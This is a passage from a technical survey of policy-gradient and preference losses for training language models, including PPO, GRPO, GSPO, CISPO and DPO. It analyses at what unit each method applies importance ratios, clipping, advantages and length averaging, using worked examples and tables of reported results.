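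| α | Mean squared error of the estimated improvement | Cosine similarity to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.296 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 2.90 | 1 (exact on average) |

A partial correction improved both measures. Siboni argues that it helps most when late tokens can still change the reward and when the best choice depends on the prefix. If the first token determines the reward, later tokens have an advantage of zero, so their large weights correct nothing. On scheduling problems, the correction helped when Siboni used it for a short initial period with heavy reuse of each batch. It was useless or harmful when applied throughout training, or when clipping already limited the bias from reuse.

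Cai and colleagues' Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization (TAPO) uses the geometric mean of the ratios up to each token, w_t^(1/t). This keeps the variance small but removes most of the correction. With a divergence of 0.001 per token, a typical prefix weight at token 5,000 is about 0.08, while TAPO's weight is almost always within 0.2% of 1. The current token's own ratio also has little effect, since doubling it at that token would raise the weight by only about 0.014%.

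TAPO narrows its clipping range roughly in proportion to 1/√t, from 0.2 on either side of 1 at the first token to 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above at the end. This looks like the opposite of CTPO's rule, but

−c√t ≤ ln w_t ≤ c√t is the same condition as −c/√t ≤ ln w_t^(1/t) ≤ c/√t.

With matching constants, the two rules would clip the same tokens, but CTPO would weight the rest by the product, while TAPO would use a number close to 1. TAPO's benefit therefore probably comes mostly from choosing which tokens to exclude. This explanation fits Cai and colleagues' own tests, in which training collapsed suddenly without clipping and was highly unstable with the exact product.

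### Segments of a response

A segment is a run of consecutive tokens that share one weight. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SSPO*, start a new segment at each blank line, on the theory that blank lines often separate steps of reasoning. They also tried splitting at periods and at single line breaks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were 43.7 for periods, 45.3 for single line breaks and 45.5 for blank lines. The last two scores are too close to show which separator is better.

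HISPO sets boundaries where the old model was uncertain. Lai-Dang and Shin measure this uncertainty with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They smooth the entropy along the response and place boundaries at the highest peaks, keeping a minimum distance between them. They say their results do not prove that these boundaries mark changes in meaning.

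The exact weight for a segment would be the product of its tokens' ratios. Multiplying the reward by this product estimates the average reward of a policy that uses the new model for that segment and the old model everywhere else. The product corrects for both earlier and later tokens within the segment, but not for tokens in other segments. In a 1,000-token response split into 50-token segments, only about 5% of the 499,500 pairs of tokens fall within the same segment.

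SSPO and HISPO use the geometric mean of each segment's ratios instead of the product. The table shows how this affects the spread of the log weight, again with a divergence of 0.001 per token.

| Unit | Standard deviation of ln(product) | Standard deviation of ln(geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 50-token segment | 0.22 | 0.0045 |
| 1,000-token response | 1.0 | 0.0010 |

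Using a longer segment strengthens the correction when the weight is the product of the token ratios, but weakens it when the weight is their geometric mean. The geometric mean has no simple interpretation as an estimate of the new model's reward. In practice, it smooths out unusual token ratios and makes the tokens in a segment pass or fail the clipping limits together.

SSPO and HISPO both start from a single advantage for the whole response. SSPO applies it to every segment, while HISPO divides it among the segments, giving larger shares to those with higher average entropy. A segment's share does not depend on its length, so when average entropy is equal, each token in a 10-token segment gets ten times the credit of a token in a 100-token segment. Entropy is higher where the old model was more uncertain, but an uncertain passage may have little effect on whether the answer is right.

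### Turns in a conversation

When a model uses tools or talks with a person, the response is already divided into turns. *Workflow-R1* (Kong, Qu et al., 2026) trains a model to solve problems by calling a series of tools. Each turn is some reasoning followed by a tool call or a final answer. The method weights each turn by the geometric mean of its token ratios and averages over turns, so a 20-token turn counts as much as a 500-token one. But every turn receives the advantage of the final outcome, so a useful search and a useless one in the same attempt get the same credit.

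Turns matter more in chat logs, where a user may rate each reply. The user's next message also depends on the reply, so one reply can affect later ratings. Suppose the first reply is either a clarifying question or a direct answer, and the two models write the second reply in the same way.

| First reply | Probability under old model | Probability under new model | Chance of thumbs-up for first reply | Chance of thumbs-up for second reply |
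|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Direct answer | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The second reply's own weight is always 1, so weighting its rating by that reply alone gives 0.70, the old model's average. That is too low, because the new model asks more questions and so gets more useful details from users. Including the first reply's weight gives the correct value, 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.82.

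Training also has to credit the first reply with the second rating. If each reply received credit only for its own rating, the model would learn to answer directly, because 0.6 is higher than 0.4. But a clarifying question earns 1.3 thumbs-ups over the conversation and a direct answer only 1.1. For ratings r_1, r_2 and so on, the exact gradient is

∇J = E_μ[Σ_k ∇ln π(reply_k) × Σ_{j≥k} C_j r_j],

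where C_j is the product of all the model's token ratios through reply j. A rating that arrives right after a reply has no continuation mismatch, because no later model text can affect it.

Siboni points out that tool outputs, like the user's messages, add no ratios even when they are unpredictable, because the conversation records what the tool returned. Each output has the same probability under both policies, so that probability cancels.

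Several algorithms for tool-using models give each turn its own advantage. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) multiplies this advantage by the new model's probability of the whole turn divided by the old model's. This corrects exactly for the change of model within a turn, but the conversation before the turn still comes from the old model. The paper bounds the resulting error by extending the argument behind TRPO to turns. *AT²PO* (2026) combines turn-level ratios with credit from a tree search. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) combines the advantage accumulated over a turn with the geometric mean of the turn's token ratios, which corrects less than their product would.

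### Weighting by the rest of the response

A weight can also cover only what comes after a token. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, use such weights in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Their method, PEAR, is meant to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, when it will have to continue from its own text. They trained models on about 100,000 correct responses from Qwen3-8B, and tried three units:

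- **Response:** every token gets the whole-response weight w.
- **Token:** each token gets the product of the ratios after it.
- **Block:** a few neighbouring tokens share the product of the ratios after the block.

The token version corrects the continuation mismatch but not the prefix mismatch, and CTPO does the opposite. In the two-token example, half of the logged responses that begin with A earn the reward. Weighting the reward by the second token's ratio raises the average to 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, the new model's success rate after an A.

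The weights PEAR uses are approximate. The token version multiplies the weight by 0.999 for every remaining token, and clipping prevents any single token from lowering a weight by more than about 8% or raising it by more than about 35%. These limits distort the product, especially when the model being trained assigns low probability to many of the example tokens.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tried weighting each token by its own ratio alone. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks after every model went through the same reinforcement learning.

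| Weight during fine-tuning | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 23% | 39% | 36% |
| Token's own ratio | 10% | 18% | 38% | 30% |
| Ratios of later tokens | 12% | 26% | 44% | 41% |

Weighting each token by its own ratio made three of the four models worse, while weighting it by the ratios of later tokens improved all four. This suggests that the rest of the response contains information that the token's own ratio lacks.

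The best unit size is less clear. On logic puzzles with the 1.7B model, the token version solved 45% on the first try, blocks of 4 solved 60%, blocks of 8 solved 68.75% and the response version solved 57.5%. With eight tries, blocks of 4 did best, at 83.75%, followed by blocks of 8 at 77.5%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend intermediate blocks as the default. But all the scores are multiples of 1.25 points, which would fit a test of only 80 puzzles. On a test that small, each score would have a standard error of about 4 to 6 points, so the evidence that blocks beat the token version is stronger than the evidence for any particular block size.

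## Identifying the unit in PPO, RLOO, GRPO, GSPO and CISPO

A training algorithm can use different units for different purposes, although researchers often call the whole algorithm "token-level" or "sequence-level". GRPO, for example, computes a separate importance ratio for each token but uses the same advantage for all the tokens in a response.

PPO, RLOO, GRPO, GSPO and CISPO all update the model by adding up token scores, ∇ln π(y_t | s_t). They multiply each score by

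importance weight × advantage × averaging factor,

and clipping can remove a score from the sum. Four questions about the loss function therefore identify its units:

- **Ratio:** Does the importance weight compare the two models' probabilities for one token or for the whole response?
- **Clipping:** When a ratio leaves its allowed range, does the update lose one token or the whole response?
- **Advantage:** Does each token have its own advantage, or do all the tokens in a response share one?
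- **Averaging:** Does the loss add up a response's tokens, divide by the response's length, or divide by the number of tokens in a group of responses?

In code, the ratio is usually easy to identify. The software subtracts each token's old log-probability from its new one. Exponentiating each difference separately gives the token ratios, exponentiating their sum gives the whole-response weight w, and exponentiating their average gives the geometric mean of the token ratios.

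A loss can also contain two ratios with different denominators. In one method in *Regularized Score Centering* (2026), the importance weight corrects for the policy that generated the response, while clipping depends on how far the model has moved from a separate snapshot. The token from the earlier example had a probability of 0.40 in the generation software, 0.42 in the training software and 0.50 after an update. Its importance ratio is 0.50/0.40 = 1.25, and its ratio to the snapshot is 0.50/0.42 ≈ 1.19. If the token has a positive advantage and the upper limit is 1.2, clipping based on the importance ratio would remove it, but clipping based on the snapshot ratio would not.

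### PPO with human feedback

For each token, PPO maximizes

min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t),

where A_t is the token's advantage and the clip function moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. There is no limit in the other direction. A token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 5 gets five times the usual downward push.

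In *Lecture 4* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert explains that clipping never activates if the algorithm makes one update per batch of responses, because every ratio is 1. This assumes no training-inference mismatch. Splitting the batch into smaller ones, each with its own update, is enough to let the ratios move away from 1, so clipping can activate.

PPO also gives each token its own advantage. The reward model's score arrives at the last token, and a KL penalty usually applies at every token. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines these rewards with the changes in the value model's prediction, V, from one prefix to the next:

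A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

Here V is 0 after the last token, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. In the frozen-rice example, suppose the value model is accurate for the old model, there is no KL penalty, and the rating of "Yes, promptly" equals its expected rating of 0.90. Then δ is 0.08 for "Yes" and 0.24 for "promptly". The advantage of "promptly" is 0.24, and the advantage of "Yes" is 0.08 + 0.24λ. With λ = 0, the advantage of "Yes" is 0.08, its immediate effect on the expected rating. With λ = 1, it is 0.32, the advantage of the complete response.

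A typical λ is 0.95, which makes PPO depend heavily on the value model when responses are long. The advantage of a token 100 places before the end includes only 0.6% of the value model's prediction error at the last token. In the *Back to Basics* experiments, reward fell steadily as λ decreased from 1 to 0. When λ is 1 and the reward is terminal, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction at that prefix.

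### RLOO

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) treats the response as one action. The algorithm generates k responses to a prompt and estimates the gradient as

(1/k) × Σ_i (R_i − average reward of the other k − 1 responses) × ∇ln π(y_i | x).

The score of a response is the sum of its token scores, so RLOO adds them without dividing by length. It uses no importance ratio or clipping because it assumes the responses come from the current model.

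RLOO leaves a response's own reward out of its baseline, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. The resulting advantages differ only in scale from those obtained by subtracting the group mean. If four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO's advantages are 1 for the successful response and −1/3 for the others. Subtracting the group mean gives 0.75 and −0.25, which are three quarters as large.

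*Back to Basics* argues for dropping clipping partly on empirical grounds. In its PPO runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and turning it off made no meaningful difference. But the model in those runs changed slowly between batches, so the results are weak evidence that clipping is unnecessary in systems that reuse each batch many times, such as one that MiniMax trained with 16 rounds of updates per batch.

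A system that reuses responses and treats each one as a single action needs the whole-response weight w. Mao and colleagues therefore used a version of RLOO with a clipped w in their experiments. Papers call both this version and the version without a weight RLOO, so readers can't tell from the name whether a method uses an importance weight.

### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps PPO's token ratios and token clipping but removes the value model. For a group of G responses to one prompt, it maximizes

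(1/G) × Σ_i (1/T_i) × Σ_t min(ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i),

with A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

GRPO gives every token in response i the same advantage A_i. For four responses with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantage is 1.73 for the successful response and −0.58 for each of the others. GRPO also puts any KL penalty directly in the loss, so, unlike in PPO, the penalty doesn't affect the advantages.

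GRPO corrects each token's probability separately, although the advantage shared across a response can make it look like a method that weights whole responses. The gradient analysis in *DeepSeekMath* does not show the difference because it assumes that the old and current models are the same, so every ratio is 1 and disappears from the formula. The ratios matter only after the models have diverged.

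The factor 1/T_i is a separate choice. It gives each token in a 100-token response ten times the influence of a token in a 1,000-token response with the same advantage. The exact policy gradient sums the token scores without dividing by length, so GRPO's average update differs from it even when the responses are sampled from the current policy.

### CISPO

MiniMax introduced Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO) in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) because its researchers thought PPO-style clipping was removing important tokens. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" can mark a change of direction in a chain of reasoning. The base model gave these words low probabilities, so a few updates could raise their ratios above the clipping limit. Clipping often excluded them from the updates after the first.

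A ratio limit is much stricter for rare tokens. A token whose probability rises by just one percentage point, from 0.01 to 0.02, has a ratio of 2. A token that starts at 0.9 can never have a ratio above about 1.11, so an upper limit of 1.2 never affects it.

CISPO caps the ratio and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. In the version MiniMax used, which has no lower limit, it maximizes

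(1 / Σ_i T_i) × Σ_i Σ_t [min(ρ_{i,t}, c)] A_i ln π(y_{i,t} | s_{i,t}),

where the brackets mark the constant. Without a cap, the gradient has the same form as that of the unclipped surrogate, because ∇ρ = ρ∇ln π. The difference appears only when a ratio passes a limit. The table shows the number that multiplies a token's score before averaging, with ε = 0.2 for PPO and GRPO and an illustrative cap of c = 2 for CISPO.

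| Token ratio | Advantage | PPO or GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

CISPO keeps every token in the update and limits each token's weight, but it can keep pushing a token's probability in the same direction after PPO would have stopped. Zheng and colleagues, who proposed the first-order justification for token ratios, argue that PPO-style clipping is necessary to restrain staleness and that training can become unstable without it.

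CISPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so tokens in long and short responses to the same prompt count equally. Tokens from different prompts can still count differently. If one group contains 8,000 tokens and another contains 80,000, each token in the first has ten times as much influence as each token in the second.

### GSPO and the argument for matching units

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed GSPO as a replacement for GRPO in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. They argue that importance sampling needs an average over many samples, but GRPO calculates each token ratio from only one sample at a given prefix. As a result, they say, the ratio adds noise instead of correcting the distribution, and the noise accumulates over long responses. They also argue that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward", so the correction should apply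 to the whole response because the reward does.

The argument about single samples is weak. An importance-weighted estimate is unbiased even with one sample at each prefix, and averaging over many responses and prompts reduces the noise. If the argument ruled out token ratios, it would also rule out the whole-response weight w, because each response is a single sample from a much larger set of possibilities and w usually varies far more than a token ratio.

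The principle of matching units is better justified, because with a terminal reward, w is the weight that corrects the whole difference between the models. But a mismatch in units is not necessarily a mistake. Five months later, several of the same researchers defended token ratios with the first-order approximation, which holds only while the two models are close. Zheng and colleagues considered the exact gradient impractical because w varies too much. They used token ratios and token clipping in their experiments and left whole-response clipping for future work.

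GSPO also does not use w. Its ratio is the geometric mean

s_i = w_i^(1/T_i),

and it maximizes

(1/G) × Σ_i min(s_i A_i, clip(s_i, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A_i).

The frozen-rice answers show how this differs from both token ratios and w. The table leaves out clipping because the two models in the example are very different.

| Response | Token ratios (GRPO) | Geometric mean (GSPO) | Whole-response weight |
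|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, promptly" | 1.5 and 2 | 1.73 for both tokens | 3 for both tokens |
| "Yes, anytime" | 1.5 and 0.33 | 0.71 for both tokens | 0.5 for both tokens |

GSPO gives every token in a response the same weight, as the bandit framing requires, but the weight has the wrong size. The difference grows with length. In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues set the limits on s_i to 0.9997 and 1.0004. These look extremely strict next to the limits of 0.8 and 1.27 that they used for GRPO, but raising them to the power T gives the range of w that they allow:

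| Response length | w at the lower limit | w at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.05 | 55 |

Suppose the new model is 55 times as likely as the old one to write a given 10,000-token answer. The bandit importance weight is then 55, while GSPO's is 1.0004. GSPO therefore barely reweights responses within its clipping range, and the ratio mainly determines which responses are excluded. Mao and colleagues accordingly group GSPO with GRPO as methods with "incorrect importance weights".

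The GSPO paper gives practical reasons for using the geometric mean. Without it, changes to a few tokens could make the ratio fluctuate dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. Mixture-of-experts models were a particular concern. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model, about 10% of the experts used for a given response were different after each update, which made individual token ratios unstable.

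The geometric mean makes the size of the weight insensitive to such changes, but they can still determine whether a response is clipped. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 2 and the rest have ratios of 1, the geometric mean is 1.0007. The weight barely changes, but it exceeds the upper limit of 1.0004, so a response with a positive advantage would be clipped and contribute no gradient. In a 10,000-token response, the same token would raise the geometric mean to only 1.00007, which is within the limit.

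Clipping by response also removes many more tokens. In the GSPO paper, Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO clipped about 100 times as large a share of tokens as GRPO. *DCPO* (2025), which proposes a different form of token clipping, reports that GSPO clipped an average of more than 11% of tokens with one Qwen2.5 model and more than 15% with another. Zheng and colleagues see GSPO's success despite this clipping as evidence that GRPO's token gradients are noisy, while *DCPO* describes the clipped tokens as wasted information.

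The GSPO paper also describes a variant called GSPO-token, which lets each token have its own advantage. GSPO-token still uses the whole response's ratio and clipping limits. If all tokens have the same advantage, its gradient is identical to GSPO's.

### GSPO's effect on response length

The gradient of GSPO's objective, before clipping, is

(1/G) × Σ_i s_i A_i × (1/T_i) × Σ_t ∇ln π(y_{i,t} | s_{i,t}).

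The factor 1/T_i comes from differentiating the geometric mean, so GSPO divides by length even though its objective contains no explicit average over tokens. When the old and new models are identical, GSPO and GRPO have the same gradient, and both differ from the exact policy gradient because of this factor.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that GSPO makes responses shorter. Training raises the probability of tokens more in short correct answers than in long ones, which favours shorter text. It lowers the probability of tokens less in long wrong answers than in short ones, which favours longer text. The researchers think these effects roughly balance in GRPO. In GSPO, the lower clipping limit is usually closer to 1 than the upper limit, so clipping removes more wrong answers than correct ones and the preference for short correct answers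 dominates.

Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels 1/T_i and leaves the ratio unchanged. They compared it with GSPO on two text models, measuring average response length on a validation set and accuracy on two mathematics competitions.

| Model | Method | Average length in tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
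| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Training a vision-language model with GSPO made its responses progressively shorter, while training with GRPO did not. LUSPO kept responses longer and averaged 45.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 44.0% for GRPO and 43.6% for GSPO, but it scored below both on one of them, DynaMath.

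These results are good evidence that dividing by length affects response length, but weaker evidence for the clipping explanation. GRPO also divides by length, so something else must account for the different trends, but Liu and colleagues did not test GSPO with symmetric clipping limits. The training data also mattered, since GSPO's responses no longer became shorter when they added harder mathematics problems.

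LUSPO does not make GSPO's ratio a better importance weight. In these experiments the upper limit on the geometric mean of the token ratios was 1.0025, which corresponds to a whole-response weight w of about 12 for a 1,000-token response and 70 billion for a 10,000-token response.

### What developers of released models use

Zheng and colleagues state in the GSPO paper that Alibaba used GSPO to train its latest Qwen3 models as of July 2025. The same team later experimented with token ratios, but those experiments do not show that the team changed the algorithm for released models.

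DeepSeek combines units. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it trained that model with GRPO, using token ratios, token clipping and a shared advantage equal to the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. It also discards a whole response if its advantage is negative and

(1/T) × Σ_t ln(μ(y_t | s_t) / π(y_t | s_t)) > δ,

where δ is a threshold. The left side is −ln(w^(1/T)), so this is the same as discarding the response when its geometric-mean ratio falls below e^−δ. GSPO's lower limit has the same form. DeepSeek therefore uses the geometric mean to decide which negative responses to exclude, but token ratios to weight the rest. The mask uses the probabilities that the generation software returned, so it responds to both staleness and training-inference mismatch. DeepSeek reports that it stabilized some training runs that would otherwise have been unstable.

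In training, DeepSeek also excludes the tokens that top-p or top-k sampling excluded during generation, so that both policies choose from the same set.

MiniMax kept CISPO in its later models but changed how it calculates the advantage. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes training on agent tasks of up to 192,000 tokens, with rewards for good intermediate steps, finishing quickly and completing the task. The advantage at each step is the sum of the rewards from that step onward minus one baseline for the whole trajectory. The ratio still covers one token, but tokens at different steps can now have different advantages. Because the sum of future rewards changes over the trajectory while the baseline stays the same, the average advantage can differ from zero at particular steps. With capped ratios, this can produce the drift that Marek and Ryabinin described.

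Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 also compares each response's reward with the average for the prompt, according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), which analyses the objective that K2 shares with Kimi K1.5.

### Comparison of the algorithms

The last column of the table refers to the three mismatches from the discussion of token ratios: the choice of token at a prefix, how often the model reaches that prefix, and the value of the continuation. Clipping or capping adds further bias wherever it changes an update.

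| Algorithm | Ratio | Clipping unit | Advantage unit | Token averaging | Mismatches left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | Token | Token | Usually divides by response length | Prefix and continuation |
| RLOO with fresh responses | None | None | Response | Adds up tokens | All three, if the responses are not truly fresh |
| RLOO with clipped w | Whole response | Response | Response | Adds up tokens | None within the limits |
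| GRPO | Token | Token | Response | Divides by response length | Prefix and continuation |
| GRPO in DeepSeek-V3.2 | Token | Token, plus a mask on whole negative responses | Response | Divides by response length | Prefix and continuation |
| CISPO in MiniMax-M1 | Token, capped | None; every token stays | Response | Divides by tokens in the group | Prefix and continuation |
| CISPO in MiniMax-M2 | Token, capped | None; every token stays | Step | Divides by tokens in the group | Prefix and continuation |
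| GSPO | Geometric mean | Response | Response | Divides by response length | Nearly all of all three in long responses |
| LUSPO | Geometric mean | Response | Response | Adds up tokens | Nearly all of all three in long responses |

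## Identifying the unit in DPO and other offline preference losses

Offline preference losses use a fixed set of responses that people or other models have already judged, whereas PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms generate new responses during training. The best known offline preference loss is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. DPO's loss contains a probability ratio for each whole response, but this ratio is not an importance weight.

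### How DPO derives a reward from probabilities

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start with the bandit framing. The goal is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

E_π[R] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

For each prompt, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

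π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, but DPO doesn't need it. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another is σ(R_1 − R_2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Both responses have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The loss for one pair, with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, is −ln σ(m), where the margin m is

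m = β ln(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β ln(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)).

Each of the two terms is an implicit reward. Since a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, the implicit reward is β times the sum of the token log-ratios to the reference model. The table shows an example with β = 0.1.

| Response | Token log-ratios | Sum | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
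| Rejected | −0.1, −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.04 |

The margin m is 0.08. The update sums the scores of the chosen tokens, subtracts the scores of the rejected tokens, and multiplies the result by β × σ(−m). Since σ(−0.08) is about 0.48, each chosen token's score gets a weight of 0.048 and each rejected token's score gets a weight of −0.048. The chosen response's second token gets the same positive weight as the other chosen tokens, even though its own log-ratio is negative. DPO's unit is therefore the whole response, and the loss does not divide by length.

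### Why the ratio is not an importance weight

DPO divides by the probability under the reference model, the baseline from which the loss measures change, rather than under the logging policy. These models are the same only if the reference model generated the data. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the data as the reference when it is available. When it isn't, they fit a reference model to the chosen responses, which they say helps reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the logging policy.

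Suppose the reference model generated both responses in the example. The weight that would make the pair representative of the current model is e^0.4 × e^−0.4 = 1. If the responses came from another model that was ten times as likely as the reference to generate the rejected response but equally likely to generate the chosen one, the correct weight would be 0.1. The DPO loss and its gradient would be the same in both cases, because neither has a term for the generating model's probabilities.

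The DPO paper describes the factor σ(−m) as a "dynamic, per-example importance weight", but this is a different use of the term. The factor is large when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order and small when they put it in the right order by a wide margin. It always lies between 0 and 1, so DPO avoids the very large weights that a product of ratios can produce.

### When it doesn't matter who wrote the pairs

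DPO can leave out importance weights in principle because it learns from comparisons, and the writer of two responses does not change which one people prefer. Let p_ij be the true probability that people prefer response i to response j, q_ij the probability implied by the model, and n_ij the number of comparisons. With many comparisons of every pair, the loss approaches

Σ n_ij × [−p_ij ln q_ij − (1 − p_ij) ln(1 − q_ij)].

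Each bracket is smallest when q_ij = p_ij. If one model can match all the preferences at once, and the comparisons link all the responses, that model minimizes the sum whatever the counts are. A different logging policy would change the counts but not the solution.

This argument fails if the model cannot match all the preferences. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds a compromise that depends on how often each pair of responses is compared. In the paper's example, three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the model has a single parameter, which can make the middle response more likely relative to the worst only by making the best less likely. If comparisons between the middle and worst responses are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds, DPO makes the best response less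 likely and reduces the average reward, even with unlimited labels. With equal counts, the best response becomes more likely. Importance weights would help here, because reweighting the pairs to match samples from the uniform starting model would give equal counts.

The argument also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards fits all three preferences, and the counts again determine the compromise. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, call the independence from sampling fragile for this reason.

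Other losses can depend on the sampling policy even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Chen and colleagues study Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one. At IPO's optimum, a response's log-ratio to the reference model increases with its average chance of beating a response from the sampling policy. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0. They win 73% and 50% of the time against opponents with a reward of 0, and 99.8% and 99.3% of the time against opponents with a reward of −5. The gap between their log-ratios would therefore be about 55 times as large with the first set of opponents.

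A preference dataset usually has one pair per prompt and one label per pair, so the observed preference is 100% or 0%. The loss for that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, rather than reaching a minimum where the margin matches the true preference. The dataset also omits nearly all possible responses, so the model's probabilities for them depend on how it generalizes from the pairs it has seen. The logging policy determines which responses are included. *What Matters in Data for DPO? (2025)* points out that if good responses are missing from the comparisons, the loss has no explicit gradient that would make them more likely. Importance weights can't solve this problem either.

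### The token-level reading of DPO

*From r to Q* derives the same loss from the token-level decision process. With a KL penalty at every token, the best policy satisfies

β ln(π*(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)) = r_t + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t),

where V* is the best expected future reward from a prefix, after penalties. Each token's implicit reward is therefore its advantage under the best policy. When these are added up over a response, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the total reward minus V*(s_1), the value of the prompt. That value is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels too, and the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

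The frozen-rice example shows how this divides a terminal reward. In the table, the old model is the reference, β = 0.1, and each answer's reward is its chance of a thumbs-up.

| Response | Implicit reward of first token | Implicit reward of second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, promptly" | 0.065 | 0.089 | 0.154 |
| "Yes, anytime" | 0.065 | −0.311 | −0.246 |
| "No" | −0.246 | | −0.246 |

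Each total is the answer's reward minus 0.746, the value of the prompt. The rating comes only at the end, but the best policy's log-ratios still show that "anytime" is the mistake.

This result describes the best policy, not the updates that lead to it. In each update, DPO gives the log-probability gradient of every token in a response the same weight. It can still separate good tokens from bad ones by comparing different pairs. If "Yes, promptly" beats "Yes, anytime", the gradient terms for "Yes" cancel because the token follows the same prefix in both responses, and the update changes only the choice between "promptly" and "anytime". If "Yes, promptly" beats "No", the update gives equal weight to raising the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "promptly". How well the final log-ratios assign credit therefore depends on which pairs are in the data.

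*From r to Q* gives mostly qualitative evidence for credit assignment. Its main example adds a wrong salary and a wrong job level to a summary of a Reddit post, and the trained model's token rewards single out both errors. The paper describes this as an early sign that needs a larger study.

They also tested the theory's prediction that searching for likely responses from a DPO model should find responses with high implicit reward. Keeping five candidate continuations at each step of the search raised the win rate by 10–15% over keeping one. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate.

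The token-level reading helps interpret a trained model's probabilities, and it justifies using DPO when the true reward arrives at several points in a response. The loss is the same, so this reading does not change the unit of the update or correct for the source of the data.

### Losses that compare something else

Some losses do change the unit. SimPO, which Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen proposed in 2024, removes the reference model and divides by length. Its margin is

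(β/T_w) ln π(y_w | x) − (β/T_l) ln π(y_l | x) − γ,

where T_w and T_l are the lengths of the two responses and γ is a target margin. SimPO therefore compares average log-probabilities per token. All tokens in a response still get the same push, but the push is smaller in longer responses. With no denominator, nothing in the loss could serve as an importance ratio.

KTO, from Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues in 2024, suits the chatbot log with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it does not need pairs. It compares a response's whole log-ratio with z, an estimate of the KL divergence between the current model and the reference. For a thumbs-up, it maximizes

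σ(β × [ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − z]).

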